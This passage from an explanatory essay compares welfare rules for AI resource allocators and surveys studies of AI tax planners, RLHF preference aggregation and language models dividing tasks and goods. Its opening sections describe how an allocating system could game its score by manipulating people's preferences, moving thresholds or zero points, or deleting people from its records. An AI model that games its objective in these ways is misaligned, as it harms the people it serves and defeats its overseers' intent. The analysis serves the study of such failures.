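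An allocator can do the equivalent by making people content with little. Suppose welfare numbers come from satisfaction ratings, and a campaign that uses 2 units of resources would make Ana rate her life 10 instead of 2 without changing anything else in it. Leximin can raise the lowest rating to 11.6 with the campaign but only to 7.3 without it, so it runs the campaign and gives Ana 3.1 units instead of 10.7. By her original standard, her life then rates 3.6 instead of 7.3.

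Claimants may change their own preferences too. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed people who develop expensive tastes and then need more resources to reach the same welfare as everyone else. Leximin gives these people more resources, while the utilitarian rule gives most to people who gain a lot of welfare from each unit.

Some scores depend on a constant, and a system that can change the constant can raise its score without improving anybody's life. If the sufficientarian threshold falls from 10 to 2, all four people count as having enough before the system allocates anything. A prioritarian rule is similarly vulnerable to changes in where zero is set on the welfare scale. At γ = 1, adding 10 to everyone's welfare number reduced Ana's allocation from 4.3 units to zero.

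The list of people is another input. If Ana disappears from the database, leximin can raise the lowest recorded welfare to 15, because the AI no longer has to spend 10.7 units on her. Which changes to the list raise the score depends on the rule.

| Score to maximise | Whose addition raises it | Whose removal raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Anyone above 0 | Anyone below 0 |
| Average welfare | Anyone above the average | Anyone below the average |
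| Sum of √w | Anyone above 0 | Nobody |
| Sum of −1/w, all above 0 | Nobody | Anyone |
| Lowest welfare | Nobody | The worst-off person |
| Headcount | Anyone at or above the threshold | Nobody |
| Lowest total shortfall | Nobody | Anyone below the threshold |

For a fixed population, maximising the total or the average gives the same result, and adding a constant to a prioritarian curve makes no difference. Both choices can change the result once a system can influence who is counted or who is born. With 0.1 − 1/w instead of −1/w, adding anyone above 10 raises the score, so the critical level is 10. Maximising the total also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. For any population with excellent lives, there is a much larger one with a higher total whose members have lives barely worth living.

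### What the remedies cost

Measuring the chosen person again is the easiest way to protect against the optimiser's curse. In the first example, the system would need to repeat only one of the 1,000 measurements, and the person rated 2.6 would score about 1 on average in a second, independent measurement. This fails if both measurements share the same mistake, as the two straight lines did. A randomised trial avoids that problem by measuring results directly, but it is slow. The Swiss trial began in 2020 and produced its results in 2026, and even with 2,000 cases it couldn't distinguish an effect close to zero from one of 4 points.

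Another protection is to act on a cautious estimate. Bastani and colleagues describe methods that maximise a lower bound on the improvement instead of the best guess. If the system subtracts two standard deviations from each estimated gain, the person rated 2.6 from thin records scores 0.6 and the one rated 2.2 from good records scores 1.7. But people with thin records will then rarely get anything under the utilitarian rule. For welfare levels, it isn't clear whether a high or a low estimate is cautious. If the system assumes the worst about Ben's starting welfare and puts it at 1, it makes the mistake that left Ana at 5.7.

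A cap on departures from a baseline limits how much harm any single error can do. Suppose nobody's share may differ from an equal split by more than 2 units, so everyone gets between 1 and 5. With correct figures, the utilitarian rule then gives 5 units each to Cho and Dee and 1 each to Ana and Ben, for a total welfare of 63.5, compared with 73 without the cap. If Ben's gain is overstated as 4, the true total is 59.5 with the cap and 49 without it. The cap therefore lowers total welfare by 9.5 when the figures are right and raises it by 10.5 with this error, so on total welfare alone it is worthwhile only if the chance of the error is above about 47%. The case for the cap is stronger for anyone who also values the unit that Ana always gets under it. In practice, the baseline is often past policy, and a cap then preserves whatever was unfair about that policy.

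The system can also spread the supply across many people with high estimates instead of giving it all to the top one. In the example with the misplaced decimal point, sharing the supply among the 100 people with the highest estimates gives the mistaken record only 1% of it. The average true gain is then about 1.89 per unit, compared with 1.1 when the top-rated person gets everything. If all the figures were right, sharing would lower the average gain by only about 0.1 per unit. Jessica Taylor proposed a general version in 2016 called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a baseline set of options. It can still pick a dangerous option if the baseline includes one.

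Designers who are unsure which rule is right might average several. Half the utilitarian allocation plus half the leximin one gives Ana 5.3 units, Ben 0.7 and Dee 6, for final welfare of (4.7, 6.7, 9, 38). If Ben's gain is overstated as 4, the same method leaves Ana's welfare at 4.9, but total welfare falls from 58.3 to 46.1 because the utilitarian half goes to Ben. Averaging allocations works only for divisible goods. For other goods, the designer has to average the rules' scores, which requires deciding how much weight to give the lowest welfare relative to average welfare. Cousins shows that standard methods can optimise many mixtures of the utilitarian and worst-off rules. But no mixture helps if all the rules use the same wrong welfare figures.

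Audits discourage false reports, but they may need to be frequent. Under leximin, Ben ends up at 7.3 if he reports honestly and at 10.7 if he falsely claims to start at 1 and is not caught. Suppose the penalty for lying takes everything he has, leaving him at 0. If he cares only about his expected welfare, he still does better by lying unless the system audits at least 31% of claims. A penalty that harsh would also make Ben the worst-off person, so leximin would give him the next units.

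Audits of claimants don't stop the system from changing its own inputs. To prevent that, someone else has to control the threshold, the zero point and the list of people, and record people's preferences before the system starts to influence them. But fixed inputs go out of date. People may no longer want what they wanted years ago, and a closed list leaves out children born after it was drawn up, even if the system's decisions affect them most.

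## What AI systems have done when given allocation problems

Some researchers have trained AI systems on allocation problems to maximise a welfare function they had written down. Companies that train language models on human feedback combine many people's preferences into one score, which is in effect a welfare function. Other researchers have given language models something to divide without telling them which rule to follow.

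### A planner trained on a welfare function

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Salesforce (2020) built a small simulated economy. Four workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to raise its own utility, which rises with coins at a decreasing rate and falls with effort. Another network, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and all workers get an equal share of the revenue. The planner sees everyone's coins but not their skill or effort.

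The workers and the planner keep changing each other's situation as they learn. To keep training stable, the team first trained the workers without taxes, then capped tax rates at 10% and gradually raised the cap.

The planner's reward at each step is the change in the welfare score since the step before. These rewards add up to the final score minus the starting one, so the planner can use ordinary reinforcement learning even though the score depends on running totals of the workers' coins, which the system has to track. The match isn't exact because training discounts later rewards slightly.

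The 2020 planner maximised equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, rescaled so that it is zero when one worker has everything. For four workers, this product is a weighted sum of their coins, with weights of 2 for the poorest, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the next, and zero for the richest. With two workers, it is twice the poorer one's coins, so maximising it is maximin. The score fails strong Pareto because a gain for the richest worker alone adds nothing. It also measures coins instead of welfare, so the effort people put in doesn't count.

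Zheng and colleagues compared the trained planner with three alternatives: no taxes, the 2018 US federal schedule, and economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets tax rates based on the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the best of the three alternatives. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In a test with human participants, its tax schedule scored about the same as the Saez formula.

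In a 2021 follow-up study, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues added a second objective, an average of the workers' utilities weighted by the inverse of each worker's income. They call this utilitarian, but a utilitarian rule weights everyone equally. Their objective isn't prioritarian either, because it applies the weight to a worker's whole utility instead of to each gain.

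Suppose two workers have 10 and 100 coins and have done no work. With the paper's utility curve, their utilities are 6.3 and 43.7, and the weighted average is 9.75. If the richer worker's coins double and the poorer worker's don't change, the average falls to 9.64, because the richer worker's utility now has about half the weight. The average would still fall if the poorer worker also gained a tiny amount, so the objective violates even weak Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better off.

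With four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on this objective and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. In a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision and the Saez formula is optimal, the planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula, which is good evidence that the method can find the best policy for a given objective.

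The formula did worse in the larger economy partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. Only the most skilled worker earned between 204 and 510 coins, but when the planner raised the tax rate on that range, the two least skilled workers also lost income, because the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them. An allocator that estimates each person's gains separately would miss such effects.

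The workers also learned to lower their tax bills by earning a lot in some periods and little in others. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, but Zheng and colleagues could not intuitively explain its tax schedules. With four workers, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any real economy.

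### A language model as the planner

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, as the planner. The model's weights stay fixed. Its prompt lists past tax schedules with their welfare scores, and it proposes changes to the tax rates. The same model also simulates up to 100 workers, each with a written persona and a skill level drawn from US census data.

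The score adds up each worker's utility divided by their income before tax. If a worker's pre-tax income halves but tax rebates keep their utility the same, their part of the score doubles. A planner can therefore raise the score by getting people to earn less, so a large rise in the score doesn't mean people are proportionally better off.

In one version, each worker's utility also falls if the language model judges that someone with that persona would be dissatisfied with the taxes. An entrepreneur who dislikes taxes on principle then counts as worse off than a teacher who doesn't mind them. The planner is therefore partly maximising the model's guesses about what people want.

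With these workers, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal one, and a schedule based on Saez's approach scored 114% higher. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the language model improves on Saez, but their main comparisons show the opposite. The comparison also favored the Saez-type schedule, because the search for it started from the model's own answer and kept the best variation found.

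The planner's score depended heavily on its prompt. It reached 84.9% of the best known score with instructions both to explore new schedules and to settle on one that worked, and 63% without the instruction to settle.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

### Combining preferences in training

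When companies train a language model on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The usual formula sets the chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is an answer's score. Developers usually fit one set of scores to everyone's comparisons, as if one person had made them all, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

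When people disagree, this only roughly maximises the sum of welfare. Suppose 60 people gain 2 from A over B, on the formula's scale, and 40 people gain 6 from B over A. The utilitarian rule chooses B, by 240 to 120. Under the formula, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group chooses B 99.8% of the time. A therefore wins 53% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. This happens because once someone is nearly certain to choose an option, a stronger preference for it barely changes the comparisons.

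The score can also depend on which other answers people compared. Suppose 60 people rank A above B above C, 40 rank B above C above A, and everyone chooses accordingly. If people compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and scores higher. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B now scores higher, although nobody's ranking has changed. Ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win is a voting rule called the Borda count, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that reward models implicitly follow it. Like range normalisation, the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

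In 2025, Ali Shirali and colleagues examined what a single model should aim for when people's preferences differ. They concluded that the best target is the average of the different groups' scores, but that finding it requires some information about who made each comparison. They also studied methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. They found that no such method both reaches this target and uses the data efficiently, even with feedback from every group.

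Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a maximin alternative, in 2024. It sorts people into groups by their comparisons, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the score of the lowest-scoring group. The team reported large improvements for minority groups without losses for the majority.

But comparisons between answers reveal only differences in score. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't affect the choices the formula predicts, but it can change which answer maximin picks, as lowering Cho's numbers did in the four-person example. To use maximin, someone therefore has to decide when two groups are equally well served, because the comparisons can't show this.

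### Tasks shared out by a language model

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models as allocators in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 members, each a smaller language model. The tasks are maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. They come in 63 sequences of 50, grouped so that the same members tend to do well throughout a sequence. If a member fails, the mayor can give the task to another member.

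The number of tasks a member receives stands for that member's welfare. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of the task counts. Efficiency is the return, or successes divided by computing cost. The overall score is fairness times return.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the members with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
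| DeepSeek-V3, the best-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the model with the highest return | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

If some of the 12 members split all the tasks equally and the rest got none, fairness would equal the fraction of members who got tasks. DeepSeek-V3's allocation was therefore about as concentrated as an equal split among seven members, and GPT-5's as an equal split among five.

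Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning. All 20 leaned towards output, getting a higher return than random choice and distributing tasks less equally. But they gave up equality without gaining much output. The highest return among them was 69, compared with 122 for a simple rule that favoured the members with the best return so far. Random choice had a higher score than 15 of the models, despite its lower return.

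Suppose an allocator flips a coin for each task to choose between a rule that favours members with few tasks and one that favours high returns. If both rules solve a similar share of tasks, its fairness would be roughly 0.60 and its return roughly 59, both better than DeepSeek-V3's.

Some models judged members by reputation instead of results. The mayor starts with a table of each member's benchmark scores and then sees their successes and costs as the tasks proceed. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each member correlated 0.88 with the initial profiles and only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Relying on reputation is closer to a measurement error than to a moral view, since a model that trusts an outdated profile will allocate badly under any rule.

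"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word for what the benchmark measures. Members receive a commission for each task whether or not they succeed. If a member's welfare is the number of tasks they get, the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions of a fixed number of tasks equally, because each task adds the same amount to total welfare whoever gets it. A failed task even adds to the total, because a second member is paid for the retry. Leximin and the prioritarian rule would share the tasks as equally as possible. The return measures a benefit to the town that isn't part of any member's welfare. The benchmark's score therefore matches none of the four rules, and it isn't a social welfare function in the usual sense, because it depends on more than the members' welfare.

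The prompt instructed the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and they received the return and the Gini index after every assignment. The prompt did not specify how to weigh the two or that the models' score would be the product.

Small changes to the prompt shifted the balance between fairness and return. In prompts to ten of the models, Shi and colleagues promised rewards for equal distributions or threatened penalties for unequal ones. Either change raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a value had weaker effects. Asking for shorter reasoning made most models' allocations less equal. Shi and colleagues say that it also raised the return, but their detailed figures show a rise for only five of the nine models they tested with one-sentence reasoning, and Hunyuan-TurboS's return fell from 69 to 47.

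### Goods divided by people and by language models

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared models with people on ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. The questionnaire asked people to find the fairest way to divide a few goods. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024.

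In one problem, three people value three goods as follows, and there are also 5 units of money, each worth 1 to anyone.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and Person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up at 45. About 55% of human respondents proposed this allocation. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and Claude and Llama never. The allocation also satisfies leximin, and its total welfare of 135 is close to the maximum of 140. Reaching 140 requires giving Person 3 two of the goods and leaves Person 1 with at most the money.

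Across the ten problems, people often chose the most equal allocation. Models more often chose allocations that were efficient (nobody could gain without someone else losing) or envy-free (nobody would rather have another person's share). The allocation in which everyone gets 45 isn't envy-free, because Person 3 values Person 1's good at 50.

An AI that matched people's choices would not be following any of the four rules, though. In all but one of the ten problems, the most equal allocation is inefficient. Hosseini and Khanna illustrate the conflict with a separate example, in which two people value three goods at (45, 20, 35) and (35, 40, 25). The only perfectly equal allocation that gives anyone anything gives each person 35 and leaves one good unallocated. Another allocation gives them 45 and 65, so the equal one is worse for both and violates even weak Pareto. People who choose such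 allocations seem to care about the gap between people itself, as Parfit's egalitarians do.

The models' answers changed when they had to choose from a list. For each of five problems, Hosseini and Khanna gave them four or five allocations, most of which came from the most popular human answers. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama and Gemini almost never chose it.

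In their explanations, the models often handed out the goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which is close to the utilitarian method for additive values. Finding an equal allocation is much harder because it requires comparing whole allocations. GPT-4o and Claude may have produced utilitarian-looking answers because those are the easiest to compute, even though they chose equality when the computing had been done for them. The models also made mistakes in comparing values, and their answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed people or goods.

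When given a persona that cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced an inequality-minimising allocation about 17% of the time, and the other three models almost never did. A designer can't assume that writing "be egalitarian" in a prompt will make a model's allocations equal.

### Choices in rare-disease care

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, found a preference for equal shares. They asked 11 models to choose between two medically defensible next steps in each of 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. In each case, two values conflict, such as the patient's welfare and justice in the use of resources. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from disease databases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them.

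All 11 models gave justice priority over the patient's welfare, the patient's wishes and the avoidance of harm. Zhao and colleagues then distinguished four meanings of justice: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing resources equally, and producing the largest total benefit. The models overwhelmingly favoured sharing equally over helping those in greatest need.

Allocating by need corresponds roughly to leximin or the prioritarian rule, and allocating by total benefit to the utilitarian rule. Equal sharing of resources matches none of the four rules, though maximizing the Nash product led to equal shares in the four-person example.

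The answers also depended on who was making the decision. Models favoured justice when a committee decided, the patient's welfare when clinicians did, and the patient's wishes when the patient did. A committee decided in about 60% of the cases where the decision-maker was identifiable, so the overall preference for justice may partly reflect the mix of cases. A welfare function gives the same ranking whoever applies it, so a model whose choices change with the decision-maker isn't following one, unless the change of decision-maker also affects people's welfare.

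### Why the studies disagree

The studies by Shi and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues both tested versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The choice of models therefore can't explain most of why one study found a leaning towards output and the other a leaning towards equal shares. The tasks were very different, though.

| Study | Instruction | Task | What stood for welfare | Result |
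|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Be fair and efficient | Assign tasks one at a time | Number of tasks received | Unequal shares, modest output |
| Hosseini and Khanna, open answer | Find the fairest allocation | Construct a whole allocation | Stated value of each person's goods | Efficient or envy-free, rarely equal |
| Hosseini and Khanna, list | Choose the fairest allocation | Pick one of four or five | Stated value of each person's goods | Equal for two of the four models |
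| Zhao and colleagues | Choose the next step | Pick one of two | No welfare numbers | Equal shares over need |

Across all four rows, models tended towards equality when they chose between finished options, and away from it when they had to build an allocation step by step. Hosseini and Khanna's experiment supports this most directly, because it used the same kinds of problem in both formats, but the effect appeared in only two models. Comparing the medical cases with the town simulation cannot confirm the pattern, because they differ in too many other ways. For instance, a model may have learned from hospital guidelines that committees should treat patients alike.

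The wording of the instructions also affects the answer. "Fairest" encourages equality, "efficiently" encourages a focus on output, and a case about a costly treatment with an uncertain benefit encourages concern for other patients. None of these wordings specifies a rule, so the model's answer reflects its interpretation of the situation at least as much as its values.

To identify which rule a model follows, a test would need problems in which the four rules give different answers and the welfare numbers are unambiguous. Hosseini and Khanna's problems come closest, but they can't separate all the rules. In their two-person problem, the utilitarian rule and a prioritarian rule with γ = 1 both choose the allocation that leaves the two people at 80 and 40, while leximin chooses 45 and 65. A test would also need to vary the format, so that a model doesn't look utilitarian only because it can't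 compute the leximin allocation.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025. Later models are better at arithmetic and long tasks, which might remove some of the errors that made allocations look like moral choices. They would still have to choose which rule to follow when the prompt asks for both fairness and efficiency.
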